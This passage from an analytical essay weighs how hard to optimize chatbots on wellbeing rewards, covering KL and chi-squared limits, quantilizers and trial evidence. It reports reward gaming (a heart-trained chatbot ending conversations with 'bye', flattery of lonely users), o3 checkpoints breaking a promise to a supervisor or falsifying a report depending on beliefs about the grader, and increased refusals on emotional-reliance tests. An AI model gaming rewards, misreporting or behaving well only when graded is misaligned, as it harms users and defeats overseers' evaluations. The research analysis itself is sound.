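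If light-tailed, independent error makes optimization safe, the decline that Gao and colleagues observed needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors were not independent of true value, because the features that inflated the score also made replies worse. The reward models in Gao's experiments may also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Strong selection can fail even when errors are neither heavy-tailed nor biased. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the score is exact except for replies with a true value between −1 and 1, where it has random error with a standard deviation of 2. Selecting very high scores then picks mediocre replies with lucky errors over replies with a true value of 3 or 4. (The paper gives the average true value of the selected replies as 0, but selection still favors the better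 of the mediocre replies, so the average approaches 1.)

### Which wellbeing scores could have heavy tails

No study seems to have measured the tails of wellbeing scores, but the way a score is built shows whether heavy tails are possible. Usage counts are the most likely to have them. Most conversations are short, while a few people write to a chatbot for hours, so a reply that happens to start such a session could earn a hundred times the usual reward. Although daily use cannot exceed 1,440 minutes, Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score can behave like a heavy-tailed one if the bound is high enough.

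The raw output of a reward model has no maximum either. If one reply scores 10 points higher than another, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will prefer it 99.995% of the time. With a lead of 10,000 points, the prediction is almost the same, so the training comparisons do little to correct an absurdly high score.

Survey answers on a fixed scale, such as one to five, can't be heavy-tailed, because the scale has a maximum. The same is true of the predicted chance of a heart and of the simulated user's emotion score in *RLVER*, which stops at 100. But a sum of limited scores may have no limit. A scheme that rewards every good turn, as *EIBench* does, can give a longer conversation a higher total reward unless it also limits the number of turns.

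A bounded score rules out the catastrophic case. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy at KL divergence K from the original model can change the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most √(K/2). At 0.08 nats that limit is 0.2, so the developer can't see a very large gain without a visible change in behavior.

A score with a limited range can still reward the wrong reply. The lonely user's scores run only from 0 to 2, and the policy that maximizes them always flatters. A scale can also hide differences between chatbots that get the top rating. If users gave five out of five both to a chatbot that flattered them and to one that helped them call a friend, training on those ratings would not favor the second.

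Cutting off extreme scores therefore has a drawback. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system whose profits are truly heavy-tailed. Clipped rewards give it no incentive to prefer a moderate loss to a huge one. Wellbeing may be similar, since a reply that keeps someone alive is worth far more than a pleasant chat, but the two get similar scores on a five-point scale.

### A large change for a few people

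A developer who monitors KL divergence usually averages it over many conversations. If the policy moves by 5 nats in 2% of conversations and stays the same in the rest, the average is 0.1 nats.

Always flattering the lonely user takes a KL of 4.61 nats. If 2% of messages come from such users, a chatbot could flatter every one of them at an average KL of 0.09 nats. The true effect on each of them would fall from 0.24 to −5, but the average over all users would fall by only about 0.1. A developer who checked only the averages might overlook both the rise in KL and the fall in wellbeing.

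Training tends to concentrate change in this way. With a fixed β, replies change most where their scores differ most, and scores differ widely among possible replies to people who respond strongly to flattery. In experiments with simulated users, chatbots have learned to treat the easily influenced ones differently. A KL penalty can even encourage this, because the penalty applies only in conversations where training changes the replies.

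Developers can look for concentrated change by checking the conversations with the highest KL as well as the average. They can also limit each conversation separately with a quantilizer, which at q = 0.3 keeps the KL of every reply distribution to at most ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2 nats. To use either method well, they still need to know which large changes are harmful, because someone in a crisis may need replies very different from the reference chatbot's.

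### When the reference policy is the problem

Suppose the reference chatbot flatters the lonely user 20% of the time, is attentive 29% of the time and gives the plain reply 51% of the time. Its true effect is 0.29 − 1.00 = −0.71, so it does harm before any wellbeing training. A quantilizer at q = 0.3 flatters 67% of the time, which lowers the true effect to −3.0.

Optimizing with a KL penalty also leaves users worse off than the reference policy does. At β = 1.5, the best setting when flattery was rare, the true effect is −1.8, compared with −0.71 for the reference. The covariance between score and benefit is now negative, so the reference is the safest policy, even though its effect is also negative.

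A limit can preserve the reference chatbot's flattery even after the developer corrects the score. If the score equaled the true effect of each reply, a penalty with β = 5 would still raise the effect on the lonely user to only about −0.01, whereas always giving the attentive reply would achieve +1. This is because the penalty discourages any departure from the reference chatbot's behavior, including departures that would help the user.

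Flattery can also build up over several releases. Suppose a company trains each version of its chatbot on the same score at β = 1.5, using the previous version as the reference. Each round multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(score gap/1.5), so three rounds have the same result as one round at β = 0.5. If the original model is the chatbot that flattered only 1% of the time, the true effect reaches −0.17 after three rounds, although no version is more than 0.1 nats from the one before. The company could detect the drift by measuring every version against the original model.

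### Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence

The main reply to these objections is that they show a fault in KL divergence but not in other limits. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the chi-squared divergence, which averages the density ratio itself instead of its logarithm. χ² is about 100 when the one-in-a-million reply is raised to 1%, and 2.4 for a policy that always gives the lonely user the attentive reply. The KL divergences are in the opposite order, at 0.08 and 1.24 nats.

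Their guarantee follows from how closely the score tracks true reward under the reference policy. Rescale both to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and call them S and T, with correlation r. The part of the score that T doesn't explain is S − rT. Its average under the reference policy is 0, and its variance is

1 + r² − 2r × r = 1 − r²

Training can exploit only this unexplained part. If w is the density ratio of a reply, the new average of S − rT is the reference average of (w − 1)(S − rT). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average of (w − 1)² is χ², so

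score gain − r × (true gain) ≤ √( (1 − r²) × χ² )

Rearranging gives a floor under the true gain. At r = 0.5 it is

true gain ≥ 2 × (score gain − 0.87 × √χ²)

with gains in standard deviations.

At χ² = 1, the same inequality limits the score gain to 1. A policy that reaches this limit is guaranteed a true gain of at least 0.27. If a policy's score rises by only 0.8, the guaranteed minimum is −0.13, which no longer rules out a loss. The largest possible guarantee at χ² = 1 falls to 0.05 when r is 0.1 and rises to 0.63 when r is 0.9.

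The policy with the largest score gain has a density ratio that rises linearly with the score. Its true gain is r × √χ², which is 0.5 here, almost twice what the formula guarantees. Under a KL penalty, the ratio rises exponentially instead.

The formula also gives the right answer for the extreme reply. Suppose the score is perfect for all other replies, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. The single error then increases the score's variance so much that r is only 0.1. The guaranteed gain from raising that reply's probability to 1% is zero, which is the true gain. But if the tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite, r is undefined and the guarantee doesn't apply.

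Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1, there are tasks in which some policy improves both the score and the true reward, but no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero. In such a task, a cautious developer would keep the reference policy.

### What the chi-squared experiments found

Nobody can directly compute the occupancy measure of a policy in a complex task, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's behavior from the reference policy's. They used its output to estimate the density ratio, then subtracted a penalty based on it from the score.

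Besides the diabetes simulation and the language model, they tested three other tasks with gameable scores. In a traffic simulation, the score was average speed, and self-driving cars raised it by blocking the ramps onto a highway. In a pandemic simulation, the score left out the political cost of restrictions. In a small grid world, a robot could stand in a sprinkler, where all its tomato plants appeared to be watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with each penalty at its best strength. Higher (less negative) rewards are better.

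| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato plants | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every penalty in the table did far better than no penalty, which is evidence against the view that limits don't protect at all. The KL penalty on actions prevented disaster in all four tasks, though it barely improved on the reference policy in the pandemic task and did slightly worse than it in the diabetes task.

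Most of the advantage in the diabetes task came from measuring occupancy rather than from χ². A KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9, almost as good as −47.6. In the pandemic the best result of all, −10.2, came from a KL penalty on the situations reached. Only in the tomato world did χ² make a large difference, 9.17 against 6.86. (There it also beat training on the true reward, which presumably had not found the best policy.)

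When a chatbot gives a single reply and the conversation ends, occupancy and action probabilities coincide, so only the switch to χ² can help. In the language-model test, that switch improved the gold reward very little. For conversations that continue over many turns, these results support limiting where the conversation goes more than they support changing the distance formula.

### Why the correlation is hard to establish

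A developer needs r to set the strength of the χ² penalty, and for a wellbeing reward would have to estimate it from what happens to users. This is difficult partly because a single conversation has little influence on a person's life. Suppose r, the correlation between the score and the true effect of a conversation, is 0.5, and that this effect accounts for 1% of the variation in users' wellbeing a month later. The correlation between the score and later wellbeing is then only 0.05. A study would need to follow about 3,100 users to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation, and the developer would also need to know the 1% figure to calculate r from it.

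Differences between people can also produce a correlation that the chatbot did not cause. Cheerful users may rate most replies highly and also report doing well a month later. The reverse can happen when people write mainly on bad days. To separate the reply's effect from the user's condition, the developer would have to randomly assign different replies to similar users, which raises ethical problems when some replies may be harmful.

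The wrong outcome measure can make r look high. If a follow-up survey asks whether users feel supported, those who have come to depend on a flattering chatbot may say yes. Han and colleagues' 0.95 correlation was between predicted and actual hearts across versions of a chatbot, so it doesn't estimate r for wellbeing.

A value of r measured for one chatbot also can't be reused for another. For the lonely user, r is 0.34 when the reference flatters 1% of the time and −0.71 when it flatters 20% of the time, even though the score and the effects are the same. In the second case, the score isn't a valid proxy under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, and a developer who reused the old estimate after a model update would have no guarantee.

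### What a policy learns to pursue

All these distances compare how policies behave, and two policies can behave the same way for different reasons. Suppose a grader reliably rewards attentive replies. One chatbot's replies depend on what the user needs, while another's depend on what it has learned about the grader. As long as the grader rewards what the user needs, the two chatbots give the same replies and therefore have the same KL and χ² distances from the reference.

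Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at the AI safety organization Apollo Research and at OpenAI tested for this difference in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one thing and the developer prefers the opposite, and the other copy's documents swap these preferences. The difference in behavior between the copies shows whose preference the model follows.

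The method needs the two parties to want different things. When documents in early trials described only one party's preference, models often inferred that others would want the same thing, so a change in behavior did not show whom they were following. Højmark and colleagues then checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four coding tests.

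They applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, the models followed the grader more as training went on. The increase was clear on average across 14 coding tests, though weak or uncertain in some. The models' behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

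The result was more striking in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same widening gap. The late checkpoint can look either more honest or far less honest than the early one, depending on what it believes about the grader. If a wellbeing chatbot behaved like this, good results in a graded test would be weak evidence that it treats users well when it expects a different grader or none.

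These results give some support to early stopping, since the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. They don't show that a KL limit would have the same effect, because Højmark and colleagues compared checkpoints and did not vary the distance from a reference policy. They also tested only coding and agentic tasks, and they note that a model may seek reward in one setting and not in another.

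Other models show much weaker effects. Without training to cheat, gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader by an average of 33 percentage points on one coding-style choice, and Kimi K2.5 by 2 points. Training them to exploit flaws in their tests raised these figures to 86 and 15. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but did not find the effect.

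Researchers have begun to study why such tendencies spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which describes how a trait spreads when it is correlated with success. In its simulations, traits that correlate with reward become more common even though nothing rewards them directly.

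The lonely user's chatbot could pick up a habit in this way. Suppose half of its attentive replies and all of its flattering ones end by urging the user to write again soon. The score doesn't depend on this ending, but KL-penalized training at β = 1.5 raises the ending's frequency from 15.5% to 25%. A limit slows the spread of every such habit, good or bad. A quantilizer also caps the increase, making a habit at most 1/q times as common as before in replies to a given message.

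That maximum applies to habits that are visible in the text, and reward-seeking may not be. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as developers scale up reinforcement learning, because tracking what the grader rewards works in almost any task. The blog post *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which more varied training favors reward-seeking, even when it starts out very rare. Wellbeing training alone may be too narrow to have this effect. But many chatbots have already gone through broad reinforcement learning by the time a developer adds a wellbeing reward, so the reference policy may already be a reward-seeker. In that case, a limit would keep the new policy close to a reward-seeking one.

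## The case that a limit costs too much

A limit holds back good changes along with bad ones, and the loss is clearest when the score has no fault to exploit. Suppose the lonely user's chatbot never flattered anyone before training and gave the attentive reply 29% of the time. If a cautious developer trained it at β = 1.5, it would give that reply 44% of the time. The user would miss more than three quarters of the possible improvement, and the limit would not have prevented any flattery.

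Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to quantilizers and satisficers in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for keeping very capable AI from seriously harming humanity. A satisficer accepts the first option whose score passes a threshold. Both designs assume that a system must search harder to find a way of gaming its reward than to find the behavior its designers wanted. Shah and colleagues expect "a significant performance cost" because the designs restrict all of a system's planning and execution, and they doubt that the added safety would be worth it.

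This is a prediction, and Shah and colleagues note that researchers had not tried most of these methods in the most advanced systems. They also have in mind agents that carry out long plans, and a limit probably reduces performance more for these agents than for a chatbot. Suppose 80% of the options in the top tenth would work. A chatbot that picks one reply at random from the top tenth succeeds 80% of the time, but an agent that picks this way at each of 20 steps, all of which must work, succeeds about 1% of the time. The passage is about how a finished system chooses among options, but the objection also applies to KL penalties and early stopping.

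Shah and colleagues are more hopeful about limiting how far ahead a system learns to plan. An overseer rewards each step for looking sensible, regardless of later results, so the system has little to gain from an elaborate scheme. But the system may never learn to plan over long periods. This would be a serious loss for a wellbeing chatbot, whose most important effects may appear weeks after a conversation.

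### What chatbots have done for wellbeing

How much good a limit could prevent depends on how much good a chatbot could do, and randomized trials have produced very different estimates of that. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

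One session of chatbot advice had almost no lasting effect on wellbeing compared with a chatbot conversation about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one score, whose unit is roughly a standard deviation. The advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group right after the conversation and 0.02 lower at follow-up, where the 95% interval for the difference was −0.07 to 0.04. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so both conversations might have helped or harmed people equally. A filter also removed harmful advice before anyone saw it.

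A longer program for distressed people did much better. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 977 Israeli students to 12 weeks with a therapy chatbot called Kai, to group therapy or to a waiting list. On a 100-point wellbeing scale, students with the chatbot gained 8.9 points more than those on the waiting list and 5.6 more than those in group therapy. These differences are about 0.6 and 0.4 standard deviations of the starting scores. The advantage was still there three months later, though only 64% of the students completed the follow-up survey.

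Some of this advantage came from other students getting worse. The waiting-list group's decline accounts for more than a quarter of its gap with the chatbot group. Anxiety also rose during group therapy, which makes that therapy a weak comparison. The students also knew which treatment they were getting and reported their own symptoms.

Reviews that pool smaller trials find moderate effects on depression and weaker ones on other outcomes. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found depression symptoms 0.40 standard deviations lower than in comparison groups across ten studies, but anxiety symptoms only 0.03 lower across eight. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* found depression symptoms 0.25 standard deviations lower across seven trials with 533 people, and no significant effect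 on loneliness.

The averages hide large differences between trials. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pools 11 trials with 2,220 people and finds an average effect of −0.46, with an interval from −1.02 to 0.10. It estimates that the effect in a new setting could range from −1.50 to 0.58. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* finds an average effect of −0.43 for adolescents and young adults, but the most reliable results came from chatbots that retrieve prepared replies. The estimate for chatbots that generate their own text, the kind that developers train on a wellbeing reward, was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

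### Having a chatbot and training it harder

None of these trials measures how much benefit users would lose if developers limited training. A comparison with a waiting list measures the whole effect of having a chatbot, including its exercises, its daily check-ins and the attention people feel they are getting. A limit gives up only the difference in benefit between a chatbot trained gently on a wellbeing reward and the same chatbot trained harder. To measure that difference, researchers would have to randomly assign people to versions of one chatbot that differed only in how strongly developers had optimized the reward.

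The closest evidence comes from trials that changed one feature of a chatbot. Luettgau and colleagues gave GPT-4o personal information about the user in half of their advice conditions. Wellbeing at follow-up was 0.05 higher with this information than without it, but no higher than after a chat about hobbies.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a chatbot's internal activity to set how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, at five levels. They measured users' depression, anxiety, wellbeing and loneliness before and after four weeks of daily conversations. The same design could compare five strengths of wellbeing training. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) report that relationship-seeking had some effects on users' attachment to the AI, while giving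 the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations had no effect on social and emotional health.

Akbulut and colleagues also ran their own trial, in which 992 people asked for relationship advice on five consecutive days. People's views of how competent, useful and close the AI seemed changed more with repeated use than with personalization. The trial didn't measure wellbeing, but it suggests that regular use of any chatbot may have larger effects than the differences between two versions. If so, the waiting-list trials greatly overstate the benefit lost by limiting optimization.

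### Training on a broad set of traits

OpenAI has tested whether rewarding good behavior in training makes a model better in general. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) chose 15 traits, including honesty, openness to correction and protecting people's ability to decide for themselves. A language model wrote realistic conversations that put these traits under pressure in 12 fields, such as health, law and education. Each conversation came with criteria for a good reply, and the reward was based on those criteria.

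Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a normal reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations. The baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on the normal mixture. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its scores averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. It was statistically significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on three. On two tests of mental health assistance, scores rose from 0.385 to 0.479 and from 0.463 to 0.519.

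The improvements Jagadeesh and colleagues found depended on the reward. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, compared with seven under the trait reward. Training on the traits only in health conversations also improved 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. These results support the view that developers should improve the reward before they restrict its optimization. A reward with many criteria may also be harder to game, since a flattering reply that scores well for warmth would lose points for honesty.

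The researchers also added a prompt that asked both models to behave harmfully. The table gives average scores on five health and mental health evaluations.

| Added prompt | Baseline | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Give bad medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Give disallowed mental health replies | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Give careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

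The trait-trained model resisted the harmful prompts much better than the baseline did and responded to the helpful one about as much. It also resisted later training on bad medical advice, but that test compared it with a model that had no reinforcement learning, so the traits may not be the reason. If the reward were wrong, a fault it trained into the model would be just as hard to remove. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn against locking in undesirable traits.

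The study does not settle whether a limit is necessary. Every trained variant used 5% special data, so the results can't show whether twice as much optimization would have helped or harmed. In a blog post about the work, Jagadeesh and colleagues call the model "more likely to support better user outcomes", but the evidence is scores given to its replies, and no one measured what happened to users. On the sixteen evaluations that used prompts from real use, the average improvement was only 3.6 points.

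On evaluations of emotional reliance, where one score rose from 0.825 to a perfect 1, the trait-trained model refused 33 percentage points more often than the baseline. A refusal may prevent a lonely user from becoming dependent, or it may leave them with nobody to talk to, and the score doesn't measure which happens. Refusals don't explain the overall improvement, because the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when neither model refused.

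### Changing the objective

Anderson and colleagues, who argue that developers reward the wrong thing, propose three kinds of signal for long-term wellbeing. The cheapest is a score for single replies, based on behavior that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty, inviting them to consider another person's point of view, and offering comfort without endorsing everything they say. Researchers would first have to check that these markers predict how people fare.

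A more expensive signal comes from a model that predicts the outcome partway through a conversation. Let Φ be its prediction after each turn. Developers reward each turn with the change in Φ, so a reply earns credit as soon as it improves the predicted outcome. Over a conversation, these changes add up to the last prediction minus the first. If developers set the last prediction to zero and add the real outcome when it arrives, the total is the real outcome minus the first prediction. No reply can affect the first prediction, so a bad prediction can slow learning but can't change which policy earns the most reward. Anderson and colleagues point out that this method spreads a reward over time but doesn't determine what the reward should be.

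The most expensive signal comes from comparing whole conversations and favoring those that lead to less regret or greater clarity. To collect it, developers would have to contact users days or weeks later. Anderson and colleagues want to use such follow-ups first for evaluation, and for training only once researchers have validated them. They acknowledge that the data would be sparse, possibly biased and sensitive, and they would collect it only from people who opt in. To address the charge of paternalism, they would let users choose whether the chatbot carries out requests, thinks along with them or challenges them, and let them overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people.

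Their plan would still put explicit limits on unjustified agreement, manipulation and encouragement to escalate a conflict, but leave the rest of the chatbot's behavior free to change. Wahi notes that a hard constraint can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than a general penalty. For the lonely user, a developer could hold flattery at its original 1% and optimize everything else fully. The chatbot would be attentive 99% of the time, with a true effect of 0.94, compared with 0.80 for the best quantilizer. But the developer would have to know in advance that flattery was the problem and be able to recognize it, whereas a limit on overall distance also covers problems that nobody has thought of.

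### Penalizing doubtful scores instead of all change

Developers can also lower the scores they have reason to doubt, without specifying in advance what is wrong with them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) do this for best-of-n sampling in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They argue that penalties on overall distance are too conservative because they treat all unusual replies alike, including those that are better.

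Their method, which they call caution, adds a second network to the reward model. This network sees many ordinary replies and learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. It predicts well for replies like those it has seen and badly for unfamiliar ones, so a large error is a warning that the reward model may also be out of its depth. The system then chooses among the n replies by

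adjusted score = score − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 this is ordinary best-of-n.

Yu and colleagues tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning problems (BigBench-Hard). They trained the second network only on replies to GSM8K problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n, then at n = 512.

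| Test | Score alone | Score with caution | Prediction error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline in performance and also raised the peak, so users of such a system would gain both safety and performance. On the other two tests, ignoring the score and picking the most familiar reply worked best. This suggests that when a reward model is poor, staying close to ordinary behavior works better than balancing familiarity against the score, so these results hardly support optimizing harder.

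Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety tasks, but they tested it only on problems with a correct answer. Wellbeing may be a difficult case, because the method detects unfamiliar replies and flattery is familiar. In the lonely user's case, the method would select the attentive reply if it penalized the flattering one by over a point more. But if the reference chatbot often flattered people, the second network would learn to predict flattery well and hardly penalize it. An unusually frank reply that did someone lasting good might lose more points. Training a policy on the adjusted score would also be riskier than selecting among finished replies, since the policy could learn to write replies that the second network predicts well and that still earn too high a score.

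### How likely must harm be?

If neither a better reward nor a selective penalty is reliable enough, the developer has to decide whether a general limit is worth the lost benefit. Suppose training harder would raise the average user's wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations if it went well, and lower it by 0.5 if it went badly. The gain matches the personalization benefit in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, and the loss is an assumption. The gain would move a typical person from the 50th to the 52nd percentile of wellbeing, and the loss would move them to the 31st.

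Let p be the chance that training goes badly. A limit that prevents both outcomes is worthwhile on average if

p × 0.5 > (1 − p) × 0.05

This holds when p is more than 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. The threshold changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Limit pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| Gain of 0.05, loss of 0.5 | 9% |
| Gain of 0.2 instead of 0.05 | 29% |
| Limit averts only half the loss | 17% |
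| Limit gives up only 44% of the gain | 4% |
| Harm counts twice as much as benefit | 5% |
| Harm counts five times as much | 2% |

The 44% figure is the largest average loss from early stopping in Karwowski and colleagues' simulated worlds. The smallest average loss was 10%, which would put the threshold at 1%.

No one knows p for a chatbot trained on a wellbeing reward. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion and therapy chatbots, describes harms such as dependence as documented in some groups of users, but says their causal effects across a population have not yet been measured. Counting users who get worse would overstate p, because some would get worse anyway. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, roughly 6% to 8% of people in every condition developed clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, including the condition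 where people only talked about hobbies.

There are good reasons to count harm more heavily than benefit. If p is the share of users harmed, rather than the chance that a whole release fails, then at the 9% threshold ten people each get a benefit they would probably never notice for every one who suffers a substantial loss. That person did not agree to bear the loss for the others, and the company caused it. Some losses, such as a suicide, are also permanent, whereas a developer who has been too cautious can loosen the limit later, for instance with a KL budget that grows as data accumulate.

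Shah and colleagues accept a precautionary approach for severe harms, meaning harms to humanity as a whole, because developers can't wait to see such harms before preventing them. Most harm from a wellbeing chatbot would be much less severe, and developers could observe and correct much of it. Even for severe harms, Shah and colleagues don't expect limited optimization to be worthwhile.

The argument against giving extra weight to harm a chatbot causes is that someone who stays depressed because a limit made the chatbot's reply bland is as badly off as someone whom a different reply made depressed. A developer who counts the second person five times as much would accept up to five cases of preventable depression to avoid causing one. The users with the most to gain may also be the worst off. In the trial by Shoshani and colleagues, very lonely students used the chatbot about twice as much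 as the least lonely and improved more.

Extra weight can also count the same worry twice. Developers have reason to expect their scores to overstate benefits and miss harms, which is a reason to raise p or lower the expected gain. If they have already done so, a further multiplier for uncertainty makes the limit stricter than the evidence warrants. A multiplier for consent or responsibility is a separate moral judgment, and a trial can't determine its value.

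Letting users choose, as Anderson and colleagues propose, answers part of the objection about consent. If the company explained the risks of a more strongly optimized chatbot honestly, a person could accept them much as a patient accepts the risks of a treatment. But consent protects people least when they already depend on a chatbot, because they may well choose the version that makes them feel most wanted.

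## What happened when chatbots were trained on users' reactions and emotions

Developers have trained chatbots on heart emojis, thumbs-up ratings, judgments of which reply is more engaging, and the moods of simulated users. Most of these rewards measure approval, engagement or a passing emotion, and none measures lasting wellbeing. These projects are the closest available evidence on how a wellbeing reward would fail, because a developer would probably build one from similar signals. Three of the projects, at Meta and OpenAI, involved real users.

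### Hearts and farewells

Han and colleagues, who built Meta's reward model for heart reactions, also trained chatbots on it. They started from a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and combined three reward models, for hearts, helpfulness and safety. Each reward model scored replies to its own set of messages. The chatbot wrote four replies to every message, and training pushed it toward the highest-scoring one. A KL penalty limited its drift from the original model.

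The three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. After about 10,000 training steps, Han and colleagues randomly assigned users of Meta's chatbot to one of the versions. Each version answered at least a million messages.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average score from the heart model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
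| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on adversarial messages | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% in the moderate version (95% interval about 1% to 19%) and by 28% in the aggressive one (19% to 37%). If hearts were the true objective, there would be no overoptimization, since both the score and the hearts were still rising at the highest weight.

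But the replies had changed in other ways, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot also began to end conversations for no reason. Users often leave a heart as they say goodbye, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get one. When one user kept typing gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn.

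The word "bye" accounts for little of the increase in hearts. If an extra 2% or so of replies contain it and those replies get hearts at twice the usual rate, hearts should rise by about 2%, but they rose by 28%. Most of the gain must have come from the warmer tone and other ways of closing a conversation.

Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user says they are unhappy. The baseline offers to listen and asks what is on their mind. The moderate version makes a similar offer but adds that tough times are temporary and lists resources instead of asking the question. The lonely user would lose the question that begins the attentive reply. Training on hearts taught a real chatbot to send people away, unlike the invented flattering reply, which keeps the user coming back. A developer who looked only for signs of dependence would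 have missed this failure.

### How much moderation helped

The moderate version also seems to have visibly gamed the reward, though Han and colleagues found visible gaming only in the aggressive one. The moderate version nearly tripled the rate of "bye" and halved the follow-up questions, and in one of their examples it answers a greeting by saying that it was nice chatting. Its weight on hearts was a third of the aggressive version's, and its increase in hearts was also about a third as large, but its increase in "bye" was 62% as large.

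The lower weight avoided the endless farewells and reduced helpfulness less. Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, in which only gaps between scores matter. The gaps of 0.07 and 0.25 points mean that annotators would prefer a typical baseline reply to a lower-weight one about 52% of the time, and to a higher-weight one about 56% of the time. Safety got slightly worse, by the same amount at both weights. The experiment therefore supports moderation, but it doesn't identify a level of training on hearts without gaming.

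It also gives a reason not to rely on a KL penalty, since all three versions had one. Han and colleagues did not report or vary its strength, so a stronger penalty might have worked better. But raising the frequency of farewells from 0.72% to 2.8% takes only 0.017 nats of KL divergence from the baseline version, and a penalty that prevented this would prevent almost any useful change. A cap on the density ratio would not have ruled it out either, since farewells became 3.9 times as common and a quantilizer with q = 0.25 can make a reply up to four times as likely.

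In the formula for the ideal KL-penalized policy, tripling the weight on a reward has the same effect as dividing β by three. Judging by the moderate version, a penalty three times as strong would therefore probably have reduced the aggressive version's gaming without removing it. Trying several weights and reading the replies worked in practice. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness, which should allow "bye" where a user expects the conversation to end.

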